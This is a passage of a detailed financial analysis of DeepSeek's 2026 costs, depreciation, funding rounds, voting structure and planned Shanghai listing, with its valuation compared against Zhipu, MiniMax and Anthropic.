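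The reported loss excludes even more spending than the margin does. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, 15 times the reported loss, according to 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). It spent 1.2 billion yuan in all of 2025. The money went on renting servers and buying chips and other equipment.

The two figures can both be right because accountants count rent as a cost in the months it covers, but spread the price of a purchased server over the years the company expects to use it. The yearly charge is called depreciation. DeepSeek's total costs in the seven months, after subtracting any other income, were about 1.19 billion yuan. Even if all of that had gone on infrastructure, some 9.8 billion yuan would remain to be charged in later years. Spread over five years, that would add about 2 billion yuan a year to DeepSeek's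 costs, nearly equal to its total annual rate of spending in the first half of 2026. AI chips go out of date quickly, and spreading the amount over three years would raise the charge to 3.3 billion yuan a year.

The next table estimates an ordinary month in September from this charge and Liang's run rate. The estimate holds API costs at the same share of revenue and the other costs at their earlier averages.

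| September 2026, estimated | Million yuan a month |
|---|---|
| Revenue at a run rate of $1 billion | 559 |
| Direct cost of API sales | −96 |
| Other direct costs | −26 |
| Training, salaries and other costs | −132 |
| Depreciation of new equipment over five years | −163 |
| Result | 142 |

On these assumptions, DeepSeek was already making a profit in September. With three-year depreciation, the profit shrinks to 33 million yuan a month. I would not put much weight on either number, because DeepSeek was hiring, had far more equipment to train with, and had to pay for that equipment's electricity and staff. If training, salaries and other costs had only doubled since the first half of the year, almost all of the 142 million would be gone. But if Liang's revenue figure is right, the estimate shows that the loss of 715 million yuan is already out of date as a guide to DeepSeek's finances.

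### Is training an investment or a running cost?

Whether DeepSeek has a good business depends heavily on how an investor classifies training spending. It can be seen as an investment in growth that DeepSeek chooses to make with its 83% margin on API sales, or as a running cost that it has to keep paying to have anything to sell.

There is a reasonable case for the first view. DeepSeek pays for training once, and the finished model can then answer any number of requests. If the company stopped training, it could keep selling V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, and its costs would fall sharply. Much of what it learns from one model also carries over to later ones. Latent attention led to sparse attention and then to V4's compression, and each step lowered the cost of serving every later model. Accounting that treats all of this spending as having no lasting value is probably too strict.

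The first argument for the second view is that each model sells only briefly. V4-Flash was DeepSeek's current small model for 139 days, and the first version of V4.1-Flash lasted 37 days in DeepSeek's own API. Because DeepSeek publishes the weights, competitors can sell an old model as easily as DeepSeek can, so an old model has little value as a private asset. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling about 13-fold a year, a company that stops training will have good margins on very little revenue within a year or two.

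Whether a company records training costs immediately or spreads them over a model's life makes little difference if each model is soon replaced by one that costs about the same. If a model costs 500 million yuan to train and an equally expensive one replaces it after five months, both methods record an average of 100 million yuan a month. The methods differ only if models stay on sale for years or each one costs more than the last. In the second case, spreading the cost makes the company look more profitable for a while. If the next model costs 1 billion yuan to train over those five months, the company spends 200 million a month while its accounts show 100 million.

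The rise in infrastructure spending suggests that DeepSeek is in this second situation, so investors should treat most of its training as a recurring and growing cost. Only the engineering knowledge lasts, and DeepSeek publishes much of that as well.

DeepSeek's best-known cost figure has probably made staying competitive look cheaper than it is, because it covers only the final training of one model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put V3's training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier experiments. Judging by the number of active parameters and training tokens, the main training run for V4-Pro needed about three times as much computation. At V3's efficiency, it would have cost around $16 million, or 106 million yuan. That is about a sixth of the 614 million yuan that training and research may have cost from January to July. The rest presumably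 went on experiments, other models and the later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

### Gaming chips

Liang told investors in September that DeepSeek had tested its smaller models on graphics chips made for video games. The models ran smoothly and could do most of what users need every day, according to 张. Gaming chips cost much less than the ones AI companies normally use, and running the smaller models on them could free DeepSeek's best chips for training.

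The direct saving would be modest. If gaming chips had halved the 182 million yuan of direct costs that probably come from the chatbot, the overall gross margin from January to July would have been 64% instead of 45%, but the loss would have fallen only from 715 million yuan to 624 million. Halving the cost of API sales as well would have saved another 41 million. Serving costs are already too low for further savings to cover the cost of training.

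Extra capacity could be worth more if DeepSeek really was turning away work in the summer for lack of chips, because each additional chip could then bring in several times its cost. But even the best gaming cards have only about 32 gigabytes of memory, while V4-Flash needs roughly 140 gigabytes with its parameters stored in 4 bits each. It would have to be split over at least five cards, and gaming cards exchange data slowly. A much smaller model would fit more easily but sell for less. The price of the cards could also be a problem, since 张 notes that demand for Nvidia's gaming cards and their cost rose sharply after DeepSeek released R1 in 2025.

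A model that runs well on a gaming card also runs well on a customer's own computer. DeepSeek would save money when people ran the model at home instead of using the free chatbot, but it would lose sales when API customers did the same. The customers most likely to leave would be those with simple, everyday tasks that don't need a larger model.

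## What investors paid: the two private rounds and the planned Shanghai listing

Investors have put about 156 billion yuan ($23 billion) into DeepSeek since June 2026. They lose money if they overestimate the company, so the price they paid is evidence of its value. The strength of that evidence depends on who bought the shares and on what terms.

### The first round

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in the first round, which closed in mid-June. Liang invested the most, about 20 billion. According to 金融界, the other investors included the internet company Tencent with about 10 billion yuan, the battery maker CATL and an affiliated investment firm with 5 billion, and a state fund for the AI industry with just under 1 billion.

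Liang's own purchase is weak evidence that the price was fair, so only the 31 billion yuan from outside investors tests the valuation. A founder who owns all of a company still owns all of it after investing more, whatever the valuation. Liang already owned most of DeepSeek, so most of the money he invested remained his through his stake. A high price also benefited him, because the outsiders who bought alongside him received fewer shares.

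Outlets disagree about that valuation. 金融界 puts it at nearly 400 billion yuan, 智通财经's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026) at more than 350 billion, and 第一财经's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026) at around 330 billion. All three call their figure post-money. Bloomberg put it at about $50 billion, or 336 billion yuan, according to 信報's *DeepSeek據報已籌備A股IPO 最快今年申請上市* (2026), with no indication of whether that included the new money.

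The lowest and highest figures differ by somewhat more than the 51 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised, so someone may have confused the pre-money and post-money valuations. If Bloomberg's $50 billion was pre-money, the post-money valuation was about 387 billion yuan. That fits both "more than 350" and "nearly 400", and only the 330 billion figure would be mislabeled. This reading is a guess, but it reconciles more of the reports than any other, so the calculations below use 387 billion yuan.

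### The second round

Talks about more money began within weeks. Bloomberg reported in July that DeepSeek wanted to raise at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion. By mid-July, according to the magazine Caijing, the plan was to raise 50 billion at about 500 billion pre-money and sign the contracts in late August. DeepSeek then increased the target to 80 billion and again to about 100 billion, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). The final amount was about 105.5 billion, according to earlier reports cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

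DeepSeek kept the price per share at its July level and met the extra demand by selling twice as many shares as planned.

News reports on 22 October disagreed on whether the round had closed. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) described it as a plan. Reuters, which China Daily cited, expected it to close within days. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed it. *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) also described the money as raised.

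By 19 November, DeepSeek had added a new shareholder to China's company register, a partnership named Hangzhou Chengyan, and Chengyan had registered 31 new partners, as 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reported. The investors therefore have their shares, but it is less certain that DeepSeek has all of their money. The register records what a shareholder has agreed to contribute, and companies can register that before the cash arrives. DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount.

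### Checking the price against the register

The register doesn't list the share price, but it can be calculated from what one investor paid. According to 杨's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026), a fund run by the investment firm Monolith invested 7.5 billion yuan.

1. Monolith's fund owns 7.174% of Chengyan. If that cost 7.5 billion yuan, all the partners together paid 104.5 billion.
2. Chengyan owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. If that cost 104.5 billion yuan, the whole company is worth 605.5 billion. This is the post-money valuation.
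3. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.447 million to 19.919 million yuan, so the new shares make up 17.43% of the enlarged company. At the same price, they cost 105.5 billion yuan.
4. Subtracting 105.5 billion from 605.5 billion leaves a pre-money valuation of 500 billion.

Tencent's reported investment of 10 billion yuan for 9.5653% of Chengyan also implies a valuation of 500 billion yuan. The payment figures come from press reports and could be wrong, but two wrong figures would be unlikely to both give exactly 500 billion. The valuation is therefore much better established than DeepSeek's revenue, for which no official record is available.

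At 6.713 yuan to the dollar, 605.5 billion yuan is about $90 billion. Yicai Global and most Chinese outlets instead give a post-money value of 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), which is 10 billion yuan more than the sum of the pre-money value and the new money. The discrepancy may be an addition error, and at less than 2% it hardly matters.

The new investors hold about 17% of DeepSeek. Under the original target of 50 billion yuan, they would have held about 9% of a company worth 550 billion, so doubling the target nearly doubled the share that DeepSeek sold. An investor who held 10% before the round now holds about 8.3%.

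The table combines both rounds. The second-round amounts come from multiplying each partner's share of Chengyan by 104.5 billion yuan.

| Investor | First round (billion yuan) | Second round (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | – |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL and affiliated funds | 5 | 10 |
| China Mobile | – | 8 |
| CITIC Securities | – | 8 |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 |
| Fund linked to the insurer China Life | – | 5 |
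| IDG Capital | 3 | 3.5 |
| Loyal Valley Capital | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Shixiang | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| NetEase | 3 | 2.5 |
| JD.com | 3 | – |
| State AI fund | 1 | 1 (probable) |
| Others | – | 43 |
| Total | 51 | 105.5 |

The state AI fund's second purchase is an inference. Chengyan bought slightly fewer shares than DeepSeek issued, and the remaining shares would have cost 0.98 billion yuan. The fund is the most likely buyer because it invested the same amount in June, when it was the only outside investor that did not have to invest through a partnership.

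JD.com is not among Chengyan's 31 partners, although it could have invested through one of the funds. The "others" include China Telecom, the phone maker vivo, the carmaker Geely, the appliance maker Midea and the social network Xiaohongshu.

### What the $74–75 billion refers to

The $74–75 billion in many headlines about the listing is DeepSeek's pre-money valuation in the second private round, not a valuation for the Shanghai listing. When news of CITIC Securities' appointment came out on 9 September, DeepSeek had not decided when to list, how much to raise or what valuation to seek, according to 智通财经. In a Chinese listing, the company and its bank normally settle the price near the end of the process, after asking professional investors what they would pay.

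The two numbers are easy to confuse because the private round and the listing preparations were in the news at the same time. The mistake matters because DeepSeek has since taken in the new money. If it listed at 500 billion yuan, the second-round investors would have lost 17% of what they paid. To break even, they need a valuation of about 605 billion yuan before any new shares are sold in the listing.

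The Shanghai exchange has long required big companies to offer at least 10% of their shares to the public. If DeepSeek met that minimum by issuing new shares at the second-round price, it would raise about 67 billion yuan ($10 billion).

The 500 billion yuan valuation that second-round investors agreed to also includes the cash DeepSeek had raised in the first round in June. The company spent about 11 billion yuan on infrastructure from January to July, so even if all of that came from the first round, some 40 billion was left at the end of July. Investors therefore valued the business itself at about 460 billion yuan, or 69 times the $1 billion run rate. This multiple is a somewhat better measure than 75 of how they saw DeepSeek's prospects, but only until the company spends the cash, most of which is meant for computing power.

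### Shares without votes

Nearly all the outside investors own their DeepSeek shares indirectly, through two limited partnerships, one for each round. In a limited partnership, the managing partner makes the decisions, while the limited partners supply the money and receive their part of any gains. The managing partner of both is Hangzhou Chengce, a company in which Liang owns a 99% stake.

Chengce owns 0.0001% of Chengyan, according to 智东西. That stake is worth about 105,000 yuan ($16,000) at the round's price, yet it lets Liang control how Chengyan votes shares that cost 104.5 billion yuan. The second-round investors have no votes, like most of those in the first round (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*).

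Liang still holds about 67.42% of DeepSeek directly and indirectly, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority for the most important decisions, such as merging the company or changing its articles, and his stake alone is just above that. With Chengyan's votes, he controls nearly 85%. The outside investors could not force DeepSeek to charge for the chatbot, spend less on training or list by a particular date. Their lack of control matters more than it would at most companies because Liang has told them that raising revenue is not a priority.

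First-round investors also reportedly agreed to keep their shares for five years, and new investors expected DeepSeek to shorten that to three. If the five-year period began in June 2026 and DeepSeek lists in mid-2027, first-round investors could not sell until about four years after the listing.

Chinese rules would limit the benefit of a reduction to three years. They generally require anyone who buys shares in the year before a company applies to list to keep them for three years from the purchase. The rule would cover the second-round investors if DeepSeek applies by November 2027, and the first-round investors if it applies by June.

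The restrictions suggest that the 500 billion yuan valuation understates what investors thought DeepSeek was worth. A valuation multiplies the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, as if all shares were identical. But an investor should pay less for a share that has no vote and that nobody can sell for years. If these restrictions lower a share's value by a fifth, investors who bought restricted shares at a 500 billion yuan valuation would have bought ordinary ones at 625 billion.

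Special rights, by contrast, can make the headline valuation too high, because a protected buyer can pay a high price at little risk. Venture investors often get the right to sell their shares back to the company if it fails to list by a certain date, or to be repaid before anyone else if it fails altogether. The known rights are more modest. First-round investors got financial information early and a preferential right to invest in later rounds. Monolith, IDG Capital, Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang used that preferential right to obtain shares that other buyers could not get, 杨 reported.

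### How much the demand proves

Demand was strong. DeepSeek had first proposed raising less than half as much at the same price, but it sold 105.5 billion yuan of shares and still turned buyers away. 杨 describes a would-be backer that several investment firms were competing to sign up, which DeepSeek rejected after seeing its name on a list. Investors who asked for better terms were mostly told that nothing was negotiable. The price was not too high for those who bought, and some would probably have paid more.

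The valuation had also become more attractive since July, because it had stayed the same while the reported run rate doubled. This halved the multiple, though much of the increase in the run rate came from the August price rise.

A stronger reason for doubt is that investors learned little about the company. According to 杨, DeepSeek gave them few documents. Investors could ask to see the accounts before paying, which made Liang's $1 billion figure seem more trustworthy, but they were in a poor position to insist because they could not negotiate and others were waiting to invest. Some may have seen detailed figures, since someone leaked them in August. Others probably relied on the same newspaper articles as everyone else, in which case their decision to invest adds nothing to the evidence in those articles.

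Many of the buyers also wanted something other than a return on the shares. 杨 reported that DeepSeek chose investors partly for what they could do together, and that most of the industrial companies cared more about working with DeepSeek than about the valuation. Tencent might reasonably pay 10 billion yuan for good relations with a supplier of models, even if the shares never gain in value. Several internet companies planned to start joint projects with DeepSeek after investing. These could bring in real revenue, but a shareholder's purchases are a weaker sign of what the product is worth to others, because its investment gives it another reason to buy.

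State-owned investors supplied 27% of the second round, according to 第一财经. They may have wanted a profit, but the Chinese government also wants strong domestic AI companies, and a state investor that helps fund one serves that goal whether or not it makes money. At least one state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through the partnership, 杨 reported.

Many other companies invested through some of the 31 partners. The backers of Monolith's 7.5 billion yuan fund include 13 listed companies, among them the bubble tea chain Mixue, the mining company Zijin and the video site Bilibili. They presumably left the valuation to Monolith. Fund managers usually charge a yearly fee and keep part of the profit, so these companies are paying more than the headline price for their share of DeepSeek.

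CITIC Securities has a conflict of interest. It invested 8 billion yuan through its investment subsidiary for about 1.3% of DeepSeek, and it is also preparing the listing. A bank in that position has a good view of the company's finances, so its investment is more informative than Mixue's. However, it will help set the listing price, and it gains from a high one both as an adviser and as a shareholder.

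DeepSeek had its own reasons to want a high valuation, including keeping its staff. Before June, employees had stock options but no outside price for valuing them. 金融界 reports that several important researchers left, including a main contributor to V3, who joined Xiaomi for a salary of more than 10 million yuan, and a main author of DeepSeek's first language model, who went to Tencent. An outside valuation of 500 billion yuan gave the remaining staff a reason to stay, even if it was too high, as long as they believed it.

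Finally, the price applies only to the shares DeepSeek sold, about a sixth of the total. Nobody offered the rest for sale. Liang's two thirds are worth 408 billion yuan at the second round's price, about four times what that round raised. If he tried to sell his stake, he would have to find buyers for all of it, and they would surely ask why he was selling. The Hurun Research Institute, which ranks China's richest people, put his whole fortune at only 280 billion yuan in late October. Hurun may have used the June price, which would account for most of the difference.

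The round therefore supports the 500 billion yuan valuation less well than its size suggests, though the price may still be right. The 31 partners neither studied audited accounts nor bargained over the price. A dozen purely financial investors who had done both would have been better evidence.

### The road to a listing

By July, DeepSeek had begun talking to accountants and banks about a listing. At that point it planned to finish its financial statements by the end of December, apply around the turn of the year and list in 2027, according to 字母榜. By 9 September, CITIC Securities was carrying out due diligence, which means checking the company's accounts, contracts and legal position. The two companies had not yet signed a tutoring agreement, 金融界 reported.

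China requires tutoring before a company lists. The bank teaches the company's directors and main shareholders the legal requirements for listed companies and helps correct weaknesses in the company's accounting and management. Tutoring normally lasts at least three months. The securities regulator's local office registers it at the start and checks the results at the end.

After passing that check, the company applies to the exchange, which publishes the draft prospectus and sends the company written questions. An exchange committee then votes on the application. If the committee approves, the national regulator registers the offering, and the company and its bank can set a price and sell the shares.

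According to the latest reports, from 19 November, DeepSeek is still due to submit a prospectus at the end of 2026 and list in 2027. 第一财经 gives these dates, and 郑 adds that a person familiar with the matter had confirmed CITIC's role. No registration for pre-listing tutoring appears to have been made public by early December. If DeepSeek signed the tutoring agreement the day after the news of 9 September, it could finish tutoring around 10 December and apply by the end of the year, but if it signed in early December, it would normally have to wait until March.

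The accounts could also cause a delay. DeepSeek's finance chief started only about 14 weeks before the deadline for the financial statements, and the auditors have to review three years. Most of that period should be simple to audit, because DeepSeek had almost no revenue and no outside shareholders to report to. Auditing 2026 is more difficult because of the prepaid credit, rapid growth and heavy spending on infrastructure.

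The Wall Street Journal's report of a possible listing early next year is optimistic if it means trading will begin then. Moore Threads, a loss-making chip designer, had one of the STAR Market's fastest listings, and it took just over five months in 2025 from the exchange's acceptance of its application to its first day of trading. At that speed, an application accepted at the end of December would lead to a listing in early June.

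### The STAR Market's entry tests

The STAR Market opened in 2019 with five financial tests for ordinary applicants. A company has to pass only one, and four of the five do not require a profit.

| Test | Minimum expected market value (yuan) | Other main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | A profit, with a minimum amount |
| 2 | 1.5 billion | Revenue of 200 million in the latest year, and research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years |
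| 3 | 2 billion | Revenue of 300 million in the latest year, and 100 million of operating cash flow over three years |
| 4 | 3 billion | Revenue of 300 million in the latest year |
| 5 | 4 billion | No minimum revenue, but important technology, a large potential market and results to show for the work so far |

Which tests DeepSeek can use depends on when it applies. If it applies before it has accounts for the whole of 2026, its latest full year will be 2025, when its revenue was only about 47.5 million yuan. It would fail the first four tests and need the fifth. If it waits for the 2026 accounts, which should show revenue of 3.0–3.3 billion yuan, it will pass the fourth test with about ten times the required revenue.

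For years, almost all the companies that used the fifth test were developing drugs. In June 2025 China's securities regulator opened it to AI companies and to businesses in other fields, such as commercial spaceflight. In June 2026 the exchange issued its guidance for developers of AI models, which requires them to disclose user numbers and usage. A developer with little revenue could use these figures to show progress, much as a drug company can use a clinical trial.

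Passing a listing test gives investors almost no information about whether 500 billion yuan is a sensible price. The highest market value any test requires is 4 billion yuan, so DeepSeek could lose 99% of its second-round valuation and still qualify. The exchange checks whether the company meets the rules and has disclosed what investors need to know. Chinese prospectuses carry a standard notice that neither the exchange nor the regulator vouches for the company's profitability or the value of its shares.

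### What a prospectus would reveal

A prospectus would replace many of the estimates about DeepSeek with audited figures. The exchange publishes the draft soon after the company applies, so outsiders could read it months before anyone can buy the shares. It would normally contain:

- **Revenue, costs and profit for three years and the latest part-year.** These would show whether DeepSeek really took in 475 million yuan from January to July, and whether its later sales fit a run rate of $1 billion.
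- **Revenue and gross margin by product.** If the accounts separate the API from the chatbot, readers could see how much the free service costs and whether the 82.9% margin on API sales survives an audit.
- **The five largest customers and suppliers.** A broker that accounts for a large part of DeepSeek's sales would appear here, as would a company that rents it most of its servers.
- **Accounting policies for equipment and research.** The number of years over which DeepSeek spreads the cost of its chips could decide whether it reports a profit for the autumn.
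- **Recent share issues and their prices.** These would settle the valuation of the June round. The company would also have to describe any rights to sell shares back to it.
- **Users and usage.** With the number of tokens sold, readers could finally separate the effect of higher prices from that of heavier use.

Companies can ask to leave out commercial secrets, and DeepSeek might try to withhold its largest customers' names or the details of its chips. Sales to its shareholders may also be hard to find, because Chinese rules generally require a company to list dealings with a shareholder separately, as related-party transactions, only once that shareholder owns 5%. Tencent has invested 20 billion yuan over the two rounds but owns only about 4%.

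## How the stock market values similar companies

Two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their valuations are public. On 4 December the stock market valued Zhipu at about 12 times its run rate and MiniMax at about 9 times. DeepSeek's second-round investors valued it at about 75 times its run rate, or 90 times including the money they invested.

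### How valuation by comparison works

An investor using this method finds a similar company on the stock market, divides its value by its revenue, and multiplies the result by the revenue of the company being valued. Pelham, the fictional translation company, has a run rate of $1.2 million. If a listed translation company trades at 10 times its run rate, Pelham should be worth $12 million, far less than the $30 million its investor agreed to.

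The method assumes that companies with similar growth, margins and risk should have similar multiples. Margins matter because investors want profit. If investors will pay 50 times a year's gross profit for a certain kind of business, a company of that kind with an 80% gross margin is worth 40 times its revenue, and one with a 20% margin is worth 10 times. Growth can also justify a higher multiple. If Pelham doubles its sales in a year, a price of 20 times this year's revenue is 10 times next year's. The multiple is lower when customers can easily leave, because the revenue may not last.

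DeepSeek's own multiple depends heavily on the definition.

| DeepSeek's value | Revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money, 500 billion yuan | Run rate reported in July, up to $500 million | 148 |
| Pre-money | Run rate reported in September, $1 billion | 75 |
| Post-money, 605.5 billion yuan | Run rate reported in September | 90 |
| Post-money | Likely revenue for 2026, 3.0–3.3 billion yuan | 183–202 |
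| Pre-money | Revenue for 2025, about 47.5 million yuan | 10,500 |
| Post-money | Revenue for 2025 | 12,700 |

DeepSeek sold almost nothing in 2025, so multiples of that year's revenue are little help in judging its price. They are more useful for Zhipu, which already had a sizeable business.

### The companies on 4 December

The Hong Kong share prices in the comparison below are estimates for the close of trading on 4 December. Zhipu was up 14% that morning, at about HK$400, according to now財經's *【輪證泰度】MiniMax公布新模型M4 兩日飆逾六成* (2026). It closed up just over 2%, according to 东方财富网's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌；大模型“双雄”齐涨，MiniMax涨超17%，智谱涨超2%｜港股收盘* (2026), which implies a price near HK$360. MiniMax had just announced a new model, M4, and its shares reached HK$195.8. They were up 48% that morning, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026), but closed up only about 17%, which implies a price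 near HK$155.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai and Knowledge Atlas, had 487.6 million shares at the end of November, according to its exchange filing *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026). MiniMax has roughly 350 million, including 35.6 million that it agreed to sell in July, according to 中金在线's *MINIMAX-W(00100)拟配售3560万股新A类股份及发行65亿港元于2027年到期的零息有担保可转换债券* (2026). At HK$7.8 to the dollar, Zhipu was worth about $22.4 billion and MiniMax about $6.9 billion.

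张 reported that Zhipu has announced a run rate of $1.8 billion, and that MiniMax has announced one that rose from $150 million in February to $800 million in August. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan ($108 million), up 132%, according to 凤凰网's *智谱，单日市值涨超1600亿港元* (2026). MiniMax reported revenue of $79 million, up 159%, in its annual results.

Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, went public on 19 November. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) reported that the shares were about 45% above the offer price by 4 December, which implies a value near $2.2 trillion.

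| Company | Value | 2025 revenue | Latest run rate | Growth in run rate | Gross margin | Value ÷ 2025 revenue | Value ÷ run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, pre-money | $74.5 billion | $7 million | $1 billion (September) | 2–2.5 times, July–September | 82.9% on API, 44.6% overall | 10,500 | 75 |
| DeepSeek, post-money | $90 billion | $7 million | $1 billion (September) | As above | As above | 12,700 | 90 |
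| Zhipu | $22.4 billion | $108 million | $1.8 billion (September) | 1.8 times, July–September | 18.9% on API | About 210 | 12 |
| MiniMax | $6.9 billion | $79 million | $0.8 billion (August) | 5.3 times, February–August | 25% in 2025 | About 90 | 9 |
| Moonshot | Just over $30 billion (July) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | $2.2 trillion | – | Over $30 billion (April) | – | 63% expected for 2026 | – | Under 73 |

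DeepSeek has by far the highest revenue multiples of the three Chinese companies with known revenue. Excluding the new money, investors valued it at more than three times as much as Zhipu, although its revenue run rate was little more than half of Zhipu's.

Anthropic's true multiple should be well below 73, because that figure uses April's run rate and the company's sales have presumably grown since then. Moonshot is private and publishes no accounts. Gordon reported that in July investors were about to value it at just over $30 billion, less than half the valuation DeepSeek was seeking. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which ranked above DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Arena in August, so the higher-ranked model did not bring a higher valuation.

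### How much DeepSeek's margin explains

DeepSeek's high margin accounts for much of the gap between its revenue multiple and Zhipu's. At a gross margin of 82.9%, a $1 billion run rate produces about $830 million of gross profit a year on API sales, and DeepSeek's pre-money value is 90 times that. Zhipu's API platform had a margin of only 18.9% in the spring. If that margin applied to the whole $1.8 billion, gross profit would be about $340 million, and Zhipu's value would be 66 times that. DeepSeek's multiple of gross profit would then be over a third higher than Zhipu's, whereas its multiple of revenue is six times as high.

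That may be too favorable to DeepSeek. Zhipu's margin figure is months old, and if the margin has since reached 50%, Zhipu is valued at only 25 times its gross profit. DeepSeek also has to pay for its free chatbot. Its overall margin is 44.6%, which means investors paid 167 times gross profit.

Cash also complicates the comparison. At Zhipu's multiple of 12, DeepSeek would be worth about 83 billion yuan, less than the 105.5 billion it raised in the second round alone. A company should be worth at least as much as its cash unless investors expect it to waste the money. DeepSeek still had about 40 billion yuan from the first round at the end of July, so it could have up to 145 billion from the two rounds. Adding that cash to the 83 billion gives about 230 billion yuan, still more than 60% below the post-money valuation. This estimate is generous because Zhipu's market value already includes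 its own cash.

Zhipu also has debt. Its November filing shows 20.14 billion yuan ($3 billion) of convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares at HK$892.5 each. They have no reason to convert while the shares trade at HK$360, so Zhipu will have to repay or refinance the bonds when they fall due in 2027. Adding the bonds to Zhipu's market value raises the multiple from 12 to 14.

### Zhipu's rise and fall

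Zhipu's multiple was about ten times as high in June. The prices in the table come mainly from 凤凰网, 孙's *智谱股价大跌28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿* (2026) and 可's *智谱股价跌破1000港元关口！万亿港元市值回撤后，大模型公司估值逻辑趋于转向* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Zhipu share price (HK$) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 116.2 | Issue price |
| 29 May | 1,993 | High, three days before it announced a Shanghai listing plan |
| 15 June | 1,457 | Close after a one-day rise of 33% |
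| 22 June | 2,980 | Highest price |
| 7 July | 1,610 | Close on the eve of the first release of locked-up shares |
| 13 July | 1,588 | Price of newly issued shares |
| 17 July | 1,107 | Close after a one-day fall of 28% |
| 20 July | 890.5 | Close |
| 4 December | About 360 | Close |

A US restriction on Anthropic was an obvious cause of some of the June rise. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone. Zhipu opened its GLM-5.2 model to all users the next day. When trading resumed on 15 June, Zhipu gained more than HK$160 billion in market value, according to 凤凰网, almost as much as the whole company was worth in December.

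A week later, Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). That was about $128 billion, almost 1,200 times Zhipu's 2025 revenue, though Dina (2026) questioned the $128 billion figure in *Zhipu share sale*.

Zhipu reached that price when only 2.67% of its shares were freely traded, according to the headline of 钛媒体's *万亿智谱，建立在2.67%流通盘上的资本幻觉*. That is about 12 million shares, worth some HK$27 billion at the time. When so few shares are for sale, a small number of eager buyers can raise the price a lot, and the company's market value is calculated by applying that price to all its shares. Buyers also had few alternatives, since Zhipu and MiniMax were the only listed Chinese companies specializing in AI models.

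The supply of tradable Zhipu shares grew quickly in July. The company's first *lock-up*, a set period after a listing during which shareholders agree not to sell, reportedly ended on 8 July and released about 25.7 million shares. Five days later, Zhipu finished selling 19.8 million new shares for about HK$31.4 billion. If the buyers were free to resell them, the number of tradable shares rose almost fivefold in a week.

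Locked-up shares can lower the price before anyone sells them, because investors know when the release is coming. 凤凰网 describes a widespread view that the July release date caused Zhipu's fall from its May high. Zhipu's plan to list in Shanghai also weakened the scarcity argument, because investors would soon be able to buy its shares elsewhere.

More shares alone can't explain a fall of 88% from the peak. The article also points to a global drop in technology shares and the release of Kimi K3 in mid-July. An expert it quotes thought that no Chinese developer could now keep a technical lead for long. Zhipu's run rate rose from about $1 billion in July to $1.8 billion by September, so its sales did not cause the fall. Investors cut the multiple they were willing to pay.

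MiniMax had a similar year. Its shares reached HK$1,330 before falling to HK$260.8 on 10 July, according to now財經's *00100 MINIMAX-W 個股報價*. Its lock-up had ended the day before, according to a headline alongside 第一财经's *港股收盘丨恒指涨0.24% MINIMAX涨逾10%* (2026). In December, its shares were at HK$155, slightly below their issue price of HK$165, despite a run rate about ten times its 2025 revenue.

### Cheap or expensive next to Zhipu

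In mid-July, DeepSeek looked cheaper than Zhipu by total value but more expensive relative to revenue. Zhipu was worth about HK$721 billion (620 billion yuan) on 16 July. DeepSeek was at least as famous, and its asking price of 500 billion yuan was about a fifth lower. But Zhipu's revenue run rate was at least twice DeepSeek's, and its value was about 92 times that run rate, compared with 148 times for DeepSeek.

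DeepSeek's September multiple of 75 is not directly comparable with the 1,200 that Zhipu reached in June, because the first uses a run rate and the second uses the previous year's revenue. Mixing the two measures makes DeepSeek look even cheaper. Zhipu's June value was about 128 times its July run rate. Based on 2025 revenue for both companies, DeepSeek was about nine times as expensive as Zhipu was even at HK$1 trillion.

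By December, DeepSeek was more expensive than Zhipu in total value and on both revenue multiples. Zhipu had lost about three quarters of its July value, while DeepSeek's second-round investors still paid the price per share set in July. Zhipu's fall shows that they could also lose heavily. The investors who bought Zhipu's new shares at HK$1,588, also mostly professionals, had lost 77% of their money on paper by 4 December. Those investors were able to sell, whereas DeepSeek's can't do so for years.

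Investors may pay more for a company listed in Shanghai than for a similar one in Hong Kong. Gordon notes that mainland exchanges give companies access to local retail investors, while Hong Kong has more international investors. Many Chinese companies listed in both places have a higher share price on the mainland.

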